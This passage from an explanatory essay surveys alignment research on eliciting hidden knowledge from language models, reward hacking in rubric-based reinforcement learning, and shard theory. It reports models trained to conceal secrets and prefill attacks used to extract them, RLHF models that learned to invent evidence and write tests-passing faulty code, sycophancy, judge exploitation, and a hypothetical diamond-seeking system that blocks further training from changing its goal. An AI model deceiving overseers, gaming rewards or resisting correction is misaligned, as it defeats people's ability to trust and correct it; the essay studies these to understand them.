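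This is encouraging, but a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have a very good representation of how people judge things, whereas GPT-4's training did little to teach it how a GPT-2-sized model goes wrong. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reaches a similar practical conclusion about long training. It also finds that the strong model does well only if the weak model is reasonably accurate and its confidence matches its accuracy well.

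### Labels that predict each other

Work from 2025 dropped the supervisor and returned to the idea of consistency, with a much stronger test. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole set of examples and look for labels that predict one another. If xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label and D the full set of labelled examples, the labels score

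$$\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Each term measures how well the model can predict one label after seeing all the others. If the labels follow a concept the model knows, the model might give each one a probability of 0.9, which contributes −0.11 to the score. Random labels would each get about 0.5 and contribute −0.69. Giving every example the same label would also score well, so the method subtracts points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The method starts with a few random labels, often eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time. Finally, the model trains on the labels it produced.

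This method worked as well as training on the true labels for questions about common misconceptions and for checking solutions to school mathematics problems. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of such good results, so one of them repeated the work independently with different code.

They also chose a task at which the model is much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify which one the man wrote. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, while the model reached 80 per cent, the same as when it was trained on the true answers. This result comes closer to the aim of eliciting latent knowledge than most of the others, since people could not have supplied good labels. But everyone understands the question, and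 the bloggers' own reports supply the answer.

Wen and colleagues gave the method a deliberately unfair test. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. A language model can tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the task indicated that this was the concept to use.

The method has also worked on a much larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model without human labels, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as a version trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they are an imperfect measure of how good the assistant was.

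*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods work because maximising coherence amounts to choosing the set of answers with the shortest description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. Like the complexity penalty that Christiano and colleagues considered for the reporter, this could fail if "what people would say" is a simpler pattern for the model than the truth. The methods did favour the truth on the questions about misconceptions, but educated people know those answers and have written about them at length.

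### Models that keep a secret

A model may also have learned to conceal what it knows. To study this, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). They extended the test to three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One model has a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction that it must not reveal, and a third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, the auditor, tries to guess the secret from the evidence each elicitation technique produces.

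In all three cases, the most effective techniques needed no access to the model's activations. One was the prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation also worked, perhaps because it had learned to keep the secret only in its own replies. Techniques that examine the activations also consistently helped the auditor, but less.

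*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies the Chinese Qwen3 models, which know correct facts about politically sensitive topics but have learned to conceal them, without any experimenter training them to keep secrets. Prefill attacks were again among the best ways to get the facts out, along with showing the model examples of honest answers and training it further on honesty. For detecting lies, asking a language model to classify the answers worked almost as well as possible, and probes did about equally well using less compute.

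We can learn little about human simulators from these results. Prefill attacks work when the model would naturally write the truth and a small amount of further training prevents it. If someone starts a human simulator's reply with "The truth is that", it will still continue with what a person would believe.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful test model should deliberately answer badly only when it thinks the overseer doesn't know the answer, resist attempts to extract the answer, and retain the knowledge it is hiding. Their strongest model resists elicitation far better than earlier test models while keeping the other two properties. The first property makes the test much closer to the original problem, in which training can correct only the answers people can check.

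### Asking one model about another's activations

The activation oracle is the closest thing so far to the reporter of the 2021 report. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. The oracles also worked on kinds of questions outside their training. In tests that required uncovering what an altered model was hiding, they matched or beat the best specialised techniques.

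An oracle is far more powerful than a linear probe, which lets it take nearly the same shortcut as the human simulator. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model was reading. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it alone, as any reader could. Its answers may be correct without revealing anything the model knew beyond the text. The paper proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once, which should make the oracles more accurate but would only partly remove the difficulty of evaluating them.

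Two other proposals train the model to report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces an external decoder with a second personality in the same model, which has access to the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good the oversight behind each example was, then asks it at deployment to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. The hope is that the model will extrapolate from the poor and good evaluators in training to one better than any of them. But "what a perfect evaluator would say" and "what the best evaluator in training would say" agree on every training example, so this method also depends on which of the two is more natural for the model to learn.

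### Concepts that everyone already had

The experiments concern film reviews, sums, blog authors and a diamond in a Python list. The experimenters had to choose concepts like these to grade the answers. The language models had also learned from enormous amounts of human writing that often uses these concepts. Burns and colleagues note that learning from human writing may make knowledge artificially easy to elicit, and that knowledge a future system acquires without human examples could be harder to elicit.

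So none of the experiments tests ontology mismatch, including the poem test, where the model had the concept and lacked only the information that somebody wanted it. Finding "true" with a probe in the middle layers of a language model is good evidence that such models represent truth in a form people can use, but much weaker evidence about a system that learned to predict the world from sensor data alone.

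The Game of Life would allow a more demanding test. Researchers could train a network only on the grid, have it forecast the totals that the imaginary inhabitants see, and train a reporter on the inhabitants' judgements about gliders. Since the researchers can see every cell, they could check whether the reporter finds gliders that the inhabitants would miss. But even in this test, somebody could write down in advance how to translate between cells and gliders. Researchers would have no known correct answers to check the reporter against for a concept that nobody can define in the machine's terms.

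## What happens when judges and rubrics stand in for the missing test?

Researchers who study elicitation can choose questions with known answers, and developers who train language models on mathematics or code can use verifiable rewards. For medical advice, short stories and research plans, developers have to base the reward on people's judgements or another model's grades.

### Why checkable answers worked so well

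A common training method for mathematics and code is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and answer i gets a reward Rᵢ. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one of four solutions is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model shifts towards whatever it did in the right one. The developers can assign these rewards without knowing how to solve the problem, as long as they know its answer.

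A program can check millions of solutions with very little computation, and it applies the same standard to all of them. Developers can therefore train for a long time without the model learning to please a judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of check rewards a model that reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning. But faulty reasoning usually fails on other problems, so over a large set of them the reward still favours sound methods.

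### Answers that people like

The established method for tasks without an answer key is RLHF, which trains models on human preferences. This training can make wrong answers more convincing when raters see only part of what matters, as Lang and colleagues' theory predicts.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model convinced more people but was not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Although nobody had trained the model to deceive, it had learned, for example, to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed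 the simple tests a reviewer would try. More time would presumably have helped these raters, but developers have little time to check each answer when a model produces thousands an hour.

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It updated the model on 25 April 2025 and within days began withdrawing the update because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

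The raters in the 2024 experiment wanted correct answers but couldn't recognise them. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, could recognise the flattery, and many of them liked it. A thumbs-up accurately recorded their reaction, but an answer that pleases people isn't always good for them.

### Writing the standard down

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often have a language model grade answers instead, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. A single number shows little about what the judge is rewarding. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models trained on preferences also tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and proposes giving the judge a separate rubric for each prompt. Chen and colleagues define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can check one by one.

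For a prompt x and an answer y, let c_j(x, y) be 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and let w_j be the weight of that criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a user writes that her 70-year-old father has had chest pain for twenty minutes and asks what to do. Answer A tells her to call an ambulance now and stay with him. Answer B is a well-written page about heart disease that recommends seeing a doctor next week. The rubric below is invented, but it uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0 for "essential" criteria and 0.7 for "important" ones.

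| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance at once | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that the pain may come from the heart | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Lists other symptoms to watch for | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Answer B gets the higher reward even though it could lead to the man's death. If these were the only two answers in the group, B's advantage would be +1 and A's would be −1 no matter how close their rewards were, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

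A stricter formula solves this particular problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, so extra details can't make up for the missing ambulance. It also uses a program to check any criterion that has a checkable value, such as a time or a position in a picture. A language model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. On tasks that combine pictures and text, this method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer.

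An answer C that meets all three criteria but also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug gets a reward of 1.00 under any formula, because no criterion covers doses. The judge can also misapply a criterion, such as by accepting "get help if it becomes worse" as an instruction to call an ambulance at once.

### The first gains

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using a reference answer to each prompt. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they also trained it on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than a weighted sum of the criteria. This method beat the scores given without a rubric by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms,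 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

The larger gain, on HealthBench, is less convincing because GPT-4o-mini also graded those answers, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well there too. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

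How the rubrics were written mattered a great deal. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In a further comparison on HealthBench, training on scores given without a rubric reached 23.9 per cent, and training with rubrics written without reference answers reached 32.0. Training with rubrics based on reference answers reached 35.9, about the same as the 34.8 for rubrics written by people. So part of the benefit came from good reference answers that somebody had already supplied.

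### Judge error or a gap in the rubric?

When a bad answer gets a high reward, either the judge has misapplied the rubric or the rubric has left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with one judge, then had three stronger models from different companies grade the same answers by the same rubrics. Any difference between the training judge's scores and those of the stronger models had to come from the judges.

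In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the judge from the 2025 study. It disagreed with the majority of the stronger judges on 17 per cent of medical criteria and 24 per cent of science criteria. In the other runs it was GPT-OSS-120B, which disagreed on only 8 per cent. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept, and measured how much of their weight all three stronger judges rejected:

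$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight newly accepted by the training judge but rejected by all three}}{\text{weight newly accepted by the training judge}}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. This rate is far above the judge's ordinary error rate because an answer can gain a criterion either by improving or by triggering a mistake, and real improvements become rarer as training continues. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15 and 28 per cent without rising, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

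The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer that had only some of them. In another 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

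Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics by having the three stronger judges compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained in the run with the better training judge. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

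The rubrics explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90 per cent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up under 9 per cent. Whoever writes a rubric can list what a good answer should mention, but hardly all the ways in which an answer might be false or irrelevant. During training, the answers grew longer and included more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

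No humans compared the two models' answers, so the result depends on how far we trust the three judges. On single criteria, the judges agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. That doesn't show how good their overall preferences are, and all three may simply be biased against long answers. The rise in false claims is harder to attribute to flaws in the judges.

### A judge with a planted weakness

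It is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit a real judge, because the judge has many weaknesses and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore deliberately built a weakness into the grading. One judge graded each answer by the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions.

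In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues counted hacking as starting once both the gap between the two rewards and the frequency of the feature had passed set thresholds. The final column gives the model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. Models trained without a planted weakness scored 47.4 on health questions and 33.3 on instructions.

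| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio early in training | Hacking starts at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

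The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. On both tasks, hacking started later when the ratio was lower, presumably because training for good answers initially suppressed the feature. Six runs of one small model can't establish a general rule. But self-praise, the last hack to emerge, also did the most damage, so a few hundred steps without trouble don't guarantee that serious hacking won't start later.

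The model never found the bonus in the other two runs, which rewarded blessings in the instruction task and a fixed format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in its answers to be reinforced. As in the vault example, the system cannot be rewarded for a trick it never tries.

They also tested whether a monitor could tell when hacking began from the training logs alone, without seeing the two rewards separately. A language model agent that compared early answers with late ones detected the hacking in all six runs and estimated its start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed it in three runs.

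### Changing the criteria during training

If a criterion appears in the reward at every step, a model can learn one easy way to satisfy it and use it everywhere, such as opening every answer with a summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so they can still be compared fairly.

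Suppose two answers are each one point ahead of their group under the full rubric. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other is 0.1 points ahead on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being removed, both leads average half a point, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

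They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much to run. With all the criteria in place, the largest model's score from the stronger judge on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72 per cent. Removing about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on the medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and on the science questions the drop from the peak was 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

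The peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. But to find that moment, she needs the expensive judge or a substitute. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute that doesn't require a judge. They have the model write answers when given the rubric, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those same answers without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score.

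Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start training with one rubric criterion and add another every 100 steps, in a planned order. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half. The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, the overall quality of the stories peaked at about that point, even though performance on that criterion kept improving.

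They also replace scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compares each story with the seven others written for the same prompt, and the story's reward is the share it beats. This relies on the model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one. Before any training, when Qwen3-4B wrote several stories and picked the best, its picks did beat single attempts, according to a stronger judge.

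On a fiction benchmark, the trained model beat the original in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, against 57.5 per cent for ordinary rubric training. Training with comparisons but without the curriculum reached 69.6 per cent. Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence in these studies that people notice an improvement, although the annotators didn't compare the method with ordinary rubric training. Comparing stories within a group can't detect a decline they all share, because their average reward is still one half if all eight get worse in the same way.

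Motwani and colleagues also tried dropping criteria at random, which raised the win rate on the fiction benchmark from 57.5 to 65.7 per cent but lowered it on another writing test from 61.1 to 55.4 per cent. Changing the criteria seems to slow reward hacking, but neither method can add a criterion that nobody has written.

### When experts can grade only a few answers

Sometimes experts can recognise good work but have no time to grade the hundred thousand answers that a training run may need. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, have a weaker judge give the rewards and use the expert to correct it. In one version, training goes through this loop:

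1. The expert writes comments on a sample of the model's current answers and scores them. The developers use these to improve the weak judge's instructions.
2. The model trains on the weak judge's scores for 50 steps.
3. The expert grades about 100 new answers. If their average score has fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, training stops and the loop returns to step 1. Otherwise it continues with step 2.

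The stopping rule matters because Ye and Benton found it hard to undo the damage once a model had learned to exploit the judge. In a second version, they fine-tuned the weak judge on the expert's written assessments at fixed intervals, which made the judge robust enough that the rule was no longer needed.

Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert. The table shows the performance gap recovered, where 100 per cent is the result of training directly on the expert's scores.

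| Source of the reward | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with improved instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on the expert's assessments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the research plans, improving the instructions worked no better than leaving the weak judge unchanged. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks, but only when the training included the expert's reasons. A judge trained only on the expert's numbers failed within 200 steps every time.

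These savings are large, but they may not carry over to human experts, who are less consistent than a language model and write shorter comments. The method addresses a shortage of good judgement but assumes that the expert's judgement is right. If a research plan had a flaw that the expert couldn't see, the loop would teach the weak judge to overlook it too.

### Can AI help the judge?

Giving a judge a good answer to compare with can help. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that weaker judge models became substantially more accurate when they could consult an answer from a leading model, and that stronger judges improved with answers written by people. Such answers are useful for training a small model, but they help less when the model in training is the best one available and people can't write a better answer.

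Debate doesn't need a reference answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, while others consulted a single AI adviser. Debate made people 4 to 10 per cent more accurate, depending on the topic, and helped those who already held mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. The judges could be scored because these claims had accepted answers, and the debaters could cite published evidence for them. Judges deciding which of two philosophy papers is better couldn't be scored this way, and even a perfect debate would not remove ontology mismatch.

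### What would show that a score measures quality?

Psychologists had a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which have no agreed measurement to check a test against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking the test against a theory of the trait instead. The theory predicts how the trait relates to other traits and to behaviour, and researchers see whether the test scores show those relations. If they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong. No single result proves that a test measures its concept, but the evidence can become strong as different kinds of predictions come true.

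For example, the score should separate groups that differ in the trait. Gunjal and colleagues checked this on about 3,000 medical prompts by pairing a practitioner-approved answer with a deliberately altered version. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

The score should also be unrelated to things that aren't part of the concept. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that check whether an answer contains something. This may mean the score partly reflects length, but it isn't conclusive, since a complete answer may need more words.

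Cronbach and Meehl also recommend studying how people arrive at their scores, because a test of mathematical reasoning may measure reading ability instead. For a rubric, this means examining the judge's reasons. A judge that accepts an answer for mentioning the right topic isn't measuring whether the claim is correct, even if its scores look plausible on average.

The hardest requirement for a reward is that the score still measures the same thing after training. People who take an anxiety test don't usually get thousands of attempts to raise their score. Ye and Benton calculate how one small training step changes the expert's average score J. If R_expert is the expert's score for an answer, A_weak is its advantage according to the weak judge and η is the size of the step, then

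$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{weak}}\big]$$

A training step should help if the two judges' scores are positively correlated on the model's current answers. In the experiments, the correlation fell as training changed those answers, and measuring it properly took about a thousand expert grades. A validation study done before training is therefore weak evidence that the score is still reliable a few hundred steps later.

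A rubric for philosophy could go through the same checks. Its score should drop when someone adds an equivocation to a good argument without changing its length or style. It should be higher for papers that philosophers still find worth answering after twenty years. If training raises the score, philosophers who have never seen the rubric should prefer the essays written after training to those written before. All of these checks depend on philosophers' judgement. They could show that the score follows the standards of the discipline, including any mistakes its members share.

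## If a model already has the concept, can training make it the goal?

So far we have treated reward as a measurement of the goal, and a poor one when the goal has no mechanical test. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we should instead see reward as strengthening whatever computations led the system to the rewarded action. If he is right, a reward could instil a goal it doesn't measure, provided the system was acting on the right concept when it got the reward.

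### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards rewarded actions. In the simplest of them, a system observes o, takes action a and receives reward R, and training changes the network's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here π_θ(a | o) is the probability the network gave to the action, and η sets the step size. R only scales the change. The gradient, which determines what changes inside the network, depends on how the network computed its choice.

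Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations about rubbish that led to it. Later the robot learns that the button causes the changes in its behaviour. It could press the button itself, but its training has not strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. It may also predict that pressing the button would make it lose interest in rubbish, which is a reason not to press it.

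One objection is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people care mainly about that. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if the rewarded object is the only red thing in the room, a system that wants red things does as well as one that wants reward. The vault owner's reward was ambiguous because several goals earned it equally well. Here that helps her, since wanting the diamond is one of them.

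Turner's conclusion depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses the essayist Gwern Branwen's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. AlphaZero, for instance, searches for moves that its network predicts will lead to a win. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his essay to methods without such planning. The essay therefore does not cover the SmartVault in the 2021 report, because its search can pick a trick that nobody has ever rewarded.

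Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would acquire other goals long before it knew what reward was, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason about reward early in training, and that reasoning can become stronger. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

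### Turner's recipe for a diamond-seeking system

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is Turner's attempt to apply this view to Yudkowsky's old puzzle. He wants a system that makes a great many diamonds, without requiring it to make as many as possible. The proposal is a test of aiming a system at a concept, so in the story it doesn't matter that the finished system kills everyone. Its training goes as follows:

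1. A large network learns to predict pictures, text and other data that mention diamonds more often than usual. It acquires a concept of diamond because the concept helps it predict.
2. The network learns to control a robot by imitating people in a simulation. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. Trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds. They also put other things in the diamond's place, such as a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs, and penalise the robot for approaching those.
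4. The tasks become harder, from walking across a room to solving mazes and winning simulated chess games. There is a diamond at the end of every task, so the reward keeps strengthening decisions that involve diamonds.
5. Trainers offer gambles. They penalise the robot for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five, which teaches it to prefer more diamonds on average.
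6. The system eventually understands its own training. If diamonds are still its main motive by then, it predicts that losing this motive would lead to fewer diamonds, and it prevents further training from changing it.

The penalties in step 3 are meant to stop the robot from learning to seek anything shiny. As an invented example of how they work, suppose the network has one feature for "diamond" and another for "shiny", each with a weight that affects whether the robot approaches. Both weights start at zero, so the robot approaches half the time. The table gives the average change in each weight, before multiplying by η.

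| Scene | Reward for approaching | Change in "diamond" weight | Change in "shiny" weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | +1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Other shiny stone | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Both scenes together | | +0.25 | 0 |

If it were trained only on diamonds, the robot would learn to approach diamonds and shiny things equally. The second scene cancels the effect on "shiny". But a feature for "the trainer thinks this is a diamond" would have the same values as "diamond" in both scenes, so its weight would also rise by 0.25. Adding fakes that the trainers know about doesn't separate these two features, because the trainers aren't fooled by them.

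Turner's proposal relies on the right feature being more strongly active than its rivals. He expects reward to act mostly on strongly active concepts, and suggests putting a label that reads "diamond" under the stone to activate that concept further. In the example, if the diamond feature were three times as strong as the feature for the trainer's belief, its weight would change three times as much, and it would then have nine times as much influence on the robot's choice. The same effect led a probe trained on clear cases to follow the stronger of two activations. The reward is still the same for both goals, but which one training favours depends partly on how strongly each feature is active.

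The proposal never defines "diamond", so it also avoids arguments about how pure a diamond must be. The system steers towards typical diamonds, as people do. The proposal does need the concept to exist in the network and to survive as the system learns more. Turner lists both among his open questions. For example, he wonders what happens to a desire to be "near" diamonds when a system that believed it was a robot discovers that it is running on servers in several places.

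### The coin at the end of the level

Training can easily instil a goal close to the intended one instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on about 100,000 randomly generated levels of CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters and gets 10 points for touching a coin. The coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

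This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend. The reward was correct, since only agents that touched the coin received it, but "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward on every training level. Putting the coin in a random place on even a small share of those levels made the failure less common, which supports Turner's use of varied scenes.

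In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use. They had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, rather than just a means of opening chests.

These agents learned from pixels, with no earlier training that would have given them a concept of a coin. The experiment therefore doesn't test Turner's claim that reward attaches to concepts a network already has. Turner counts videos of the agents as weak to moderate evidence for his general theory, in which a system acquires many motives, which he calls "shards", each active in certain situations.

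### Will the diamonds survive reflection?

Nate Soares doubts that a diamond motive would last. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), he predicts that a system trained only on diamonds would never learn to think well. Training it on tasks that demand thought would reward it for other things, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. It might also come to value glitter, a particular cut of stone, or being close to diamonds. Once it could examine its own motives, it would have to resolve conflicts among them, and nobody knows which would prevail. Even a weak motive might, just as people who enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it may, on reflection, side with the unease.

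Turner agrees that the system would acquire other motives, but expects them to exist alongside the desire for diamonds. If that desire is strong when the system reflects on its motives and resolves conflicts between them, the system will be less inclined to accept an outcome that produces no diamonds. A commenter replies that the motives most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, would have more influence on the outcome, because the system uses planning to reflect. The key-collecting agents make this worry more plausible, though they couldn't reflect.

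Another critic of the proposal questions how much the order of training matters. Turner's proposal depends on the desire for diamonds forming early and then keeping later, stranger concepts from taking over. But in very large networks each training step changes the parameters only slightly, and training may strengthen every concept that fits the rewards instead of elaborating the one that formed first. The critic thinks it would be too convenient if training departed from ideal statistical learning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replies that convenience is no reason for the proposal to fail, which is fair, but it isn't evidence that the proposal works. Researchers can test the effect of training order on present networks by varying it and checking which goal a system pursues when the candidate goals conflict.

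### Did language models make values easier to specify?

Turner wrote about robots, but language models soon provided a much better example of a system with human concepts. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should have made researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic about writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. MIRI's researchers had long presented this problem as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI.

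GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and it gives sensible answers when someone describes an outcome and asks whether it is good. Barnett claims that anyone can get these judgements by asking, which is more specific than claiming that GPT-4 understands human values, because a system could understand them and still lie or stay silent. He expects developers will soon be able to use such answers as an adequate "human value function", but he doesn't claim that GPT-4 wants good outcomes.

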